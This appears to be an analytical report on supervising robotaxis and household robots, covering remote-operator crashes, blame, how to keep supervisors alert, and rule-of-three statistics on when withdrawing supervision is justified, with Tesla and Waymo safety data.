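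Changing how the car uses the agent's answer may be more promising. A wrong "Yes" would have made the car wait a little longer, while the wrong "No" sent it past children who might have been about to cross. Waymo could let one agent keep the car stopped but require a second to confirm any answer that releases it near a school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. The benefit would be smaller if both saw the same unclear picture.

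### Tesla's collisions under remote control

Tesla's remote staff can take control of a robotaxi only when it is stopped or moving at 2 miles per hour or less. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found three collisions under remote control in Tesla's reports to the federal road safety regulator. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, a summary of later Electrek coverage, adds two more.

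| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The three most recent collisions caused only property damage. In Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end road. The operator trying to get it out drove onto a grassy slope and hit a stump that Tesla described as hidden. In Dallas, the operator was trying to squeeze between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV.

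Delay could have contributed to the faster crashes. At 8 miles per hour, a car travels 5.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds used in the earlier calculation. In Dallas, at 0.4 miles per hour, the car would have travelled only about 27 centimetres in that time, so the operator's difficulty judging a narrow gap through cameras may have mattered more. A person beside the car could have walked around it to check the gap.

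Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in each of the first two collisions, a safety monitor was sitting behind the wheel while a remote operator drove. The monitor in the July case had called for help because the car would not move. It is unclear whether either monitor tried to brake. When two supervisors can control one machine, each may assume that the other has noticed an obstacle.

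Electrek in July and the later UA.News summary reported that Tesla did not disclose how often operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky its remote driving is. Five collisions would be alarming if operators had taken over 50 times, but if they had taken over 5,000 times, remote driving might be better than sending a technician through traffic to retrieve each car.

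Some commentary overlooks the fact that successful interventions do not produce crash reports. Electrek notes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but that is true by definition. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, refers to remote operators "intervening 5 times", but that figure counts only known collisions, not interventions that ended without one. The reports do show that handing control to a person can create a new hazard, even at walking pace.

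### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator, such as a robot's supervisor, can take the blame for an accident even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

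After the Tempe crash, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company criminally. In September 2020, they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, published by the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

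Elish's term only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez could have stopped the car, and Uber had forbidden her to use a phone. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she would have had a few seconds if she had been watching the road. It is fair to hold her responsible for not watching. It seems less fair that she alone faced criminal punishment, given that Uber had disabled the automatic braking, removed the second operator and failed to check on her.

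The NTSB, whose job is to prevent accidents and not to assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. It addressed its recommendations to regulators, the state and Uber, which could change how companies test such cars.

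Supervisors of household robots could be in a worse position than Vasquez. If a Tau robot knocked a pan onto a child while the adult required to stay at home was answering the door, the company could argue that the household had failed to supervise it. The adult would have had no training and perhaps one second to respond. A company that relies on owners to prevent harm should have to show that ordinary owners can do so in the time available.

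Blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent returns to live work. This protects the next passenger, but an agent who expects to lose work may be slower to admit a doubtful answer that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns, though this helps only if staff believe it.

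### Keeping supervisors alert

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver has looked away from the road for several seconds. The system alerts the driver at once and sends a report to a supervisor. It would have detected the Tempe operator looking away for 26.5 seconds long before the crash. Tesla says it also uses software to detect inattentive remote staff. But a gaze camera can confirm only that somebody is looking, and drivers in Victor's study hit the obstacle while looking at it.

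Shorter shifts help with boredom and tiredness. Mackworth found that his volunteers' performance held up if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This schedule would double the cost of continuous monitoring for a company that pays people during their rests. May Mobility gives its remote agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Interiano reports that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks away from their desks. Twelve hours would be far too long for someone who had to watch a robot continuously. It is less worrying for specialists who respond to requests, since each request gives them something to do, but they still get more tired towards the end.

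Companies can also remove distractions. Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility's workstations block web browsing and video streaming. Such restrictions are easy to enforce in an office, but a company could not enforce them on an owner supervising a robot at home.

Two supervisors can catch more mistakes than one. In the earlier example, the robot made 0.1 mistakes an hour and one supervisor missed 20 percent of them, which left 0.02 harmful mistakes an hour. If two people watched and their lapses were independent, both would miss 4 percent of mistakes, and the harmful ones would fall to 0.004 an hour. In practice, both may get bored at the same time or trust each other to watch. Giving them separate duties should help, such as having one watch the robot's hands and the other watch for people, but a second supervisor still doubles the wage bill.

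Planted test events are a cheaper way to find out whether supervisors are paying attention. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which gives screeners something to find and shows their managers how many they miss. Waymo already trains agents with recordings of real events, and it could also mix old pictures of school buses, with known answers, into live requests. If an agent got 10 of 50 tests wrong, managers would have good reason to suspect a serious problem before a real bus appeared.

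Test events also make problems less rare for the supervisor. If real mistakes occur once every ten hours, adding two test events an hour would give the supervisor 21 events to notice in that time instead of one. The tests must look real, or supervisors will learn to recognise them. They must also be harmless. A company can show a remote operator a recording of a robot dropping a glass, but it should not make a robot drop one in a customer's home to see if the owner reacts. Test events are therefore much more practical for remote staff than for owners.

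### Advice in place of control

A company can also limit the damage from a supervisor's mistake by letting remote staff advise the robot but not steer it, so that the robot can reject a bad suggestion. In its letter to Markey, Zoox argued that this makes a delayed picture less dangerous, because the car would not act on guidance that conflicted with its surroundings. A Tesla operator steering remotely drove into a fence, but a Waymo car would probably reject a remote agent's suggestion to take such a path.

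The school bus case shows the limit of this protection, because the car could not reliably check an answer about signals it could not interpret confidently. Advice works best when it gives the robot information it lacks and the robot can verify that acting on it is safe. If the robot cannot verify this, it should stay put or ask a second person.

An operator might choose which bowl a household robot puts in the microwave, while fixed limits on speed and force control how the arm moves. A slow reply would then delay the task, and a clumsy operator could not swing the arm into anyone, but the operator could still choose a metal bowl by mistake. The robot must also be able to carry out the instructions by itself, so operators who still have to steer Tau's robots through making a bed cannot switch to giving instructions.

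## How much operation without harm justifies withdrawal

Supervisors cost money, lose concentration and sometimes give wrong answers, so a company has good reasons to withdraw them once its robot is safe enough without them. Withdrawal means ending continuous human supervision under stated operating conditions, such as vacuuming in a home while an adult is present. The most natural evidence that a robot is safe enough is a long period of work without a harmful mistake. The rarer the company claims such mistakes are, the longer that period must be.

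### The rule of three

Assume that a robot makes harmful mistakes at a steady average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability of n hours without a harmful mistake is then

e^(−λn)

A dangerous robot can still get through n hours by luck. Statisticians allow for this by finding the highest rate at which a clean record would still have a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is 2.996, so

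95 percent upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record alone cannot show that it is.

To show that its robots make fewer than one harmful mistake per 10,000 hours, a company needs 30,000 hours of operation without one. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take 37.5 days to reach that total. The standard is still loose, because a thousand robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year and made one harmful mistake per 10,000 hours would make 200 a year between them.

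A robot that makes a mistake along the way has not failed for good, but it needs a longer record.

| Harmful mistakes so far | Hours needed to show fewer than one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The company must keep counting from the beginning. If it resets the clock after every harmful mistake, any robot will eventually complete 30,000 hours without one. Even a robot that averages one harmful mistake every 30,000 hours, a third of the rate the standard allows, has only a 37 percent chance of completing its first 30,000 hours without one.

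### A hundred homes and one season

The rule of three assumes that the hours are independent and representative, but hours in the same home are neither. A robot that mistakes a glass hob for a worktop may do so every day, but only in homes that have one. The company then has 100 tests, one per home, however many hours each robot works, and can conclude only that fewer than 3 percent of homes are dangerous. If it expanded to 10,000 homes, up to 300 of them could be dangerous.

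A record of 37.5 days also covers only one season. A trial in spring doesn't test the robot around candles on a Christmas tree or children at home for the summer holidays. Adding robots shortens the trial, so it covers even less of the year. A company should therefore set a minimum number of homes and months as well as hours.

### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company needs

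3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into public use.

The required distance is much shorter for more common harms. Police recorded about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to match that rate. This is why published comparisons mostly concern injuries, although people fear deaths most.

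### Cheaper evidence

A company can shorten the trial if it has other evidence. In the simplest Bayesian version, that evidence counts as m clean hours already worked, and the bound becomes 3/(m + n). If it counts as 20,000 hours, a 30,000-hour trial would need only 10,000 more. But someone has to decide whether a set of laboratory tests counts as 20,000 hours or 2,000, and the company would prefer the higher number.

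Near misses are more common than harm, so their rate takes less time to measure. If at most one near miss in 100 leads to harm, a robot with fewer than one near miss in 100 hours will make fewer than one harmful mistake in 10,000 hours. Showing this takes 300 hours without a near miss, instead of 30,000 hours without harm. But the ratio has to be right for the hazard. One in a hundred near misses with a cup may end in a broken cup, but a near miss with a knife may be much more likely to end in an injury.

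Simulation can replace some real trials if engineers measure how far it departs from reality. Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, and many more in simulation only. The estimate is

average simulated result + average (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

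If a robot succeeds in 90 percent of simulations, but its success rate in the paired trials is 8 points lower in reality, its estimated real success rate is 82 percent. This method reportedly saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets engineers compare two policies after every trial and stop as soon as the difference is clear, without raising the risk of a false conclusion. The test needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

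These savings are useful for measuring success, which a robot achieves or misses in every trial, but much less useful for measuring rare harm. If no one gets burned in the paired trials, the correction for burns is zero, even if the simulator models boiling water badly. Besides, a saving of a quarter would only reduce 30,000 hours to 22,500.

### New software every two weeks

A record of operation without harm applies only to the version of the policy that was running at the time. If the company with 100 robots replaces the policy every 14 days, each version works 11,200 hours. Even if a version makes no harmful mistakes in that time, the record can only show that its rate is below about one in 3,700 hours. The fleet could therefore work for ten years without a harmful mistake and never show that the version it was running had a rate below one in 10,000 hours.

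The operator could instead update every 37.5 days, or run 268 robots to complete 30,000 hours in two weeks. But with the larger fleet, the evidence would arrive just as the version was being replaced, and more households would live with each untested policy in the meantime.

Most updates change little, so throwing away all the old evidence seems excessive. One option is to carry over a share w of it each time. The evidence then builds up to

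11,200 × (1 + w + w² + …) = 11,200 / (1 − w) hours

If w is one half, the total approaches 22,400 hours, enough to bound the rate of harm at about one in 7,500 hours. To reach 30,000 hours, the company would have to justify carrying over about 63 percent of its evidence at every update. That might be reasonable for an update that improves the robot's map of the living room, but hardly for one that changes how it carries pans.

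In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-better One*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) found that an assessor who starts from the old version's likely failure rates can be too optimistic about the new version, even if the new version is certainly better.

An invented example shows why. Before an update, a robot's policy is equally likely to be perfect or to do harm every hour. After the update, it is equally likely to be perfect or to do harm once in 1,000 hours on average. If the new policy runs for 100 hours without harm, an assessor who still uses the old odds will conclude that it is perfect, because a policy that did harm every hour would have done some by then. But there is still a 48 percent chance that the new policy is the harmful kind, because 100 hours is usually too short to reveal harm that rare.

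### What a supervised record leaves out

Companies usually have far more hours of supervised operation than unsupervised. In a July 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), a passenger described a 42-minute ride in a Tesla robotaxi as almost perfect, except that the safety driver had intervened at a railway crossing. Nobody was hurt, but people outside Tesla can't tell whether the car would have stopped by itself.

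Whether withdrawal is justified can depend on how many interventions prevented harm. A robot might operate for 30,000 supervised hours without harm, with supervisors stepping in 40 times because they feared damage. If none of the 40 incidents would have caused damage without intervention, the record supports a rate of harm below one in 10,000 hours. If ten would have, the robot makes a harmful mistake about every 3,000 hours.

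Engineers can rerun each takeover in simulation without the supervisor to estimate what would have happened. Schwall and colleagues (2020) did this for Waymo's driving in and around Phoenix, most of it with a safety driver. They counted 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, so counting only the real ones would have missed more than half. The simulated count depends on a model of how other drivers would have braked or swerved, so it could be too high or too low.

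Removing the supervisor also exposes the robot to dangerous situations that early takeovers used to prevent. An operator may ask a family to move a toy or keep a child back, and those requests stop after withdrawal. On the other hand, withdrawal eliminates some human errors, including collisions under remote control like Tesla's, if the company stops letting staff drive.

### Evidence that comes only after withdrawal

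The decisive evidence about how a robot works unsupervised comes from letting it do so. Understanding Robots, a robotics newsletter, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Regulators want to know that a self-driving car is safe before they allow large numbers of them on the streets, but they can only learn this from having large numbers on the streets. Tens of millions of miles on a private track would not be enough, because public roads are much less predictable.

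The usual reply is to withdraw supervision in stages. After n clean hours, the rule of three limits the expected number of harmful mistakes in the next m hours to

3m/n

If a company's robots have run for 30,000 hours without harm, it should expect at most 0.3 harmful mistakes in another 3,000 unsupervised hours. If it instead runs 1,000 robots for a year, that limit rises to 200. The record can therefore justify the small release but not the large one, and the small release supplies evidence for the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out the mathematics of this approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Their method requires some confidence in the system before its first unsupervised hour, so earlier tests and physical safeguards are still necessary.

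Stages also help only if each resembles the next. A year of vacuuming alone doesn't show that a robot can handle hot pans safely. Understanding Robots makes a similar point about Zoox in San Francisco, where visitors without an invitation could ride only from one storefront to about a dozen chosen destinations. Those may be the easiest trips in the city. California issues permits for self-driving cars in stages, but a company still chooses where it drives most of its miles.

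### Where Tesla withdrew its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat, and it began removing these monitors in January 2026. The dates in the table come from Understanding Robots and two Teslarati articles, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) and *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The mileage comes from Tesla's safety report, as given in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

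| Place | First rides without a monitor | Miles without a monitor to 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | January 2026 | 2,118,015 |
| Dallas | April 2026 | 608,130 |
| Houston | By July 2026 | 225,964 |
| Orlando | By July 2026 | 61,053 |
| Tampa | By July 2026 | 53,117 |
| Miami | By July 2026 | 46,262 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Not yet, as of October 2026 | None |

Tesla started cautiously, with only a handful of Austin cars running without monitors in January and about 25 driverless cars in Texas by April. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported on 20 August that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Tesla also limited operating hours, and cars in Dallas began running around the clock only on 11 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In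 the Bay Area, state rules still require a driver behind the wheel.

Before the first withdrawal, Tesla's robotaxis had covered roughly 800,000 miles with monitors and had 14 reported crashes, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one every 57,000 miles. TechSpot compared an earlier part of this record with the rate for American drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. On those figures, Tesla's cars crashed several times as often per mile as human drivers, even with monitors present to stop them.

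The comparison makes the fleet look worse than it should. The figure of 500,000 miles matches national miles driven divided by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, and counted that way, the average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Companies must also report minor bumps that no driver would report to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a police report, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

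If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would count, or one every 260,000 miles. With only three crashes, the true figure could be from about 90,000 to 1.3 million miles. The record doesn't show that the cars were much worse than human drivers, or that they were ready to operate without their monitors, who may have prevented other crashes.

Waymo had far more evidence before it took this step commercially in California, logging more than 13 million test miles there before it received its commercial driverless permit, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Tesla's customers have driven vastly further with its supervised driving software, but always with a driver ready to take over. EVXL reports one crash per 6.36 million miles for those customers in the third quarter of 2025, a figure that leaves out the minor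 bumps common in the robotaxi reports.

### Zero notable incidents

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, that record shows only that notable incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles or so, which is roughly how far an average American drives in ten years.

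The term "notable" is the company's own, and without a definition nobody else can check Tesla's count of zero. It is unclear, for example, whether a car mounting a kerb at walking pace would qualify. The bound is useful only for an event that outsiders can recognise, such as an injury or an airbag going off.

Tesla's October safety report is better on this point. It covers 3.1 million miles without monitors and lists specific kinds of incident that never occurred, along with Tesla's estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that estimate is right, the last column shows how likely human drivers would have been to have no incidents of each kind by chance.

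| Event | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with injury | 0 | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Collision with airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59 percent |

The first two zeros are evidence in Tesla's favour. The third is very weak evidence so far, because human drivers would more likely than not have achieved it too. The evidence is also weaker for any single condition or city. Tesla's cars drove 113,000 of the miles in rain, which is only enough to support an upper bound of one injury per 38,000 miles in those conditions. The bound for Miami is one per 15,000 miles, so the case for withdrawing supervision there depends almost entirely on data from Austin.

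The injury count has another weakness. Tesla Mag found that it includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla left out a crash that threw an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and sent someone to hospital. That seems fair, but the same rule would also leave out a crash in which a robotaxi brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, which could well be the robotaxi's fault.

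Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues from federal filings that robotaxi crashes are rising faster than miles. Those filings include crashes with monitors on board, but Tesla's figure of 3.1 million miles excludes miles driven with monitors, so dividing the crashes by those miles would give a misleading rate. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving, which readers need to know to use the figure.

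### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost 90 times Tesla's October figure. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them and compares them with police records for ordinary drivers in the same parts of five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
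| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In total, Waymo estimates 841 fewer crashes with injuries and 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The earlier edition, from June (Waymo, 2026), covered 220 million miles and reported nearly the same reductions, so the extra 50 million miles showed no sign of a decline in safety.

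Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo chose and adjusted the human benchmark itself. Waymo raised the human injury rate because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also reports a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent), although its own injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco. The difference arises because the human rate is more than three times as high there.

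The independent IIHS study covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, though the researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage. For crashes that a driver would normally report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a rate 4 percent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. The researchers could not study other companies, because none has to publish comparable figures.

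Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo drives better than a careful person in a modern car. It matters less to whether Waymo makes the streets safer, because old cars and distracted drivers are on those streets too. Even if the right benchmark were half the crash rate used, Waymo would still have about 64 percent fewer injury crashes.

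Philip Koopman's criticism is harder to answer by driving more miles. According to Infobae, he argues that such mileage totals can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. The cars that blocked traffic in San Francisco during the power cut would appear in a table of injuries only if someone was hurt in a crash, even though one blockage delayed an ambulance.

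Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess deaths separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths and to roads nationwide, including freeways, which Waymo's benchmark excludes.

The record also could not have justified withdrawing the human supervisor, because Waymo collected it after the withdrawal. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) had two collisions of the kind that drivers report to police. That count is compatible with a true rate of 6.3 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate in the IIHS study. Waymo accordingly says that it decides whether a car is safe enough before each software release, using tests and a safety case rather than these comparisons. It treats the crash record as a later check on whether that process works.

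That check tests the process better than it tests any one version. Waymo added about 50 million miles in three months, so a version that ran on the whole fleet for one month would cover about 17 million. If it caused serious crashes at five times Waymo's average rate, it would have about a 40 percent chance of finishing the month without one. Ordinary injuries are common enough to give an earlier warning, provided the new fault also causes them.

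### How safe is safe enough

Being as safe as a human driver is the easiest threshold to defend for a car, because the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a person driving. A lower standard would add injuries, while a much higher one could delay cars that would save lives. Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, that allowing cars onto the road when they are slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This assumes that the cars keep improving and that an early disaster does not turn the public against them.

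Fortune (2026) notes evidence that people hold driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers. In a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), respondents would tolerate driverless cars only if they were four to five times as safe. The survey concerned deaths, for which Waymo cannot yet show a ratio. Waymo's injury rate is 5.6 times lower than the human rate, which would meet the standard if it applied to injuries. Fortune also quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who doubts that anyone yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

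Homes have no comparable benchmark. Nobody appears to record how often a paid cleaner breaks a glass or burns someone per hour of work, so there would be little evidence for a claim that a household robot is safer than a person. A company could instead set a limit for each kind of harm. The table uses invented limits and assumes 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Clean hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
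|---|---|---|---|
| Broken dish | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | About half a day |
| Minor injury | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 8 weeks |
| Serious injury | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 15 years |

A company can use operating experience to show that its robots meet the first limit almost at once, and the second within a season or two if the homes are varied enough. Showing the same for the third limit, on serious injuries, would take too long to be useful. There, the case for withdrawing supervision has to rest on restricting weight, speed and force, blocking tasks such as carrying boiling water, and running tests that deliberately create the danger.

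Who sets these limits should depend on who could be harmed. An owner can reasonably accept a few broken dishes in exchange for a clean kitchen, since the dishes are theirs, but cannot accept a burn on behalf of a visiting child. Similarly, a pedestrian is exposed to the risk of somebody else's taxi ride and gains nothing from it. A public authority should set the limit for harm to people who did not choose the robot. At a minimum, it should require the robot to be as safe as a human doing the same task, both on average and for each exposed group. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which show 93, 86 and 82 percent fewer injury crashes, are useful because an average could look good even if one of those groups became worse off.

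### When supervision should return

Supervisors should return when the conditions that justified withdrawing them no longer hold. A move to a city with snow is one such case, because Waymo acknowledges that its comparison includes no appreciable snowfall. An update that changes how a robot handles knives or pans is another. In both cases, the company can bring supervisors back for the new conditions only.

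A withdrawal plan also needs a rule, written in advance, for when to bring supervisors back. Suppose the limit is again one harmful mistake in 10,000 hours, which the 100 robots together work in 12.5 days. Even at the permitted rate, they would by chance make four or more harmful mistakes in about 2 percent of such periods. There are 29 periods in a year, so a rule that brought supervisors back after four mistakes in one period would have a 43 percent chance of doing so needlessly within the year. A threshold of five lowers the chance to about 10 percent. But if an update made the robots five times as dangerous, that rule would catch the change in the first period only 56 percent of the time, and only after at least five harmful mistakes.

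Counting is therefore acceptable for chipped plates but much too slow for injuries. One serious injury, or a dangerous pattern that has not yet hurt anyone, should be enough to stop the task across the fleet until investigators know the cause. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that federal regulators are examining claims that Tesla's cars exceeded speed limits near schools, although none of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury. Regulators would learn nothing more about the speeding by waiting for one.

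Supervision can return abruptly, as it did at Cruise. In October 2023, a car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. When it began driving again in 2024, it had people behind the wheel.

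Cruise could put drivers back in its cars because they still had steering wheels. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla could put a monitor in one but not a driver. A household robot company that had let its operators go would have a similar problem, since 1,000 robots would need 1,000 trained people within days. Before such a company withdraws anyone, it should show that it can switch off a single task in every home at once, and that a household can manage without that task until the robot can do it safely again.
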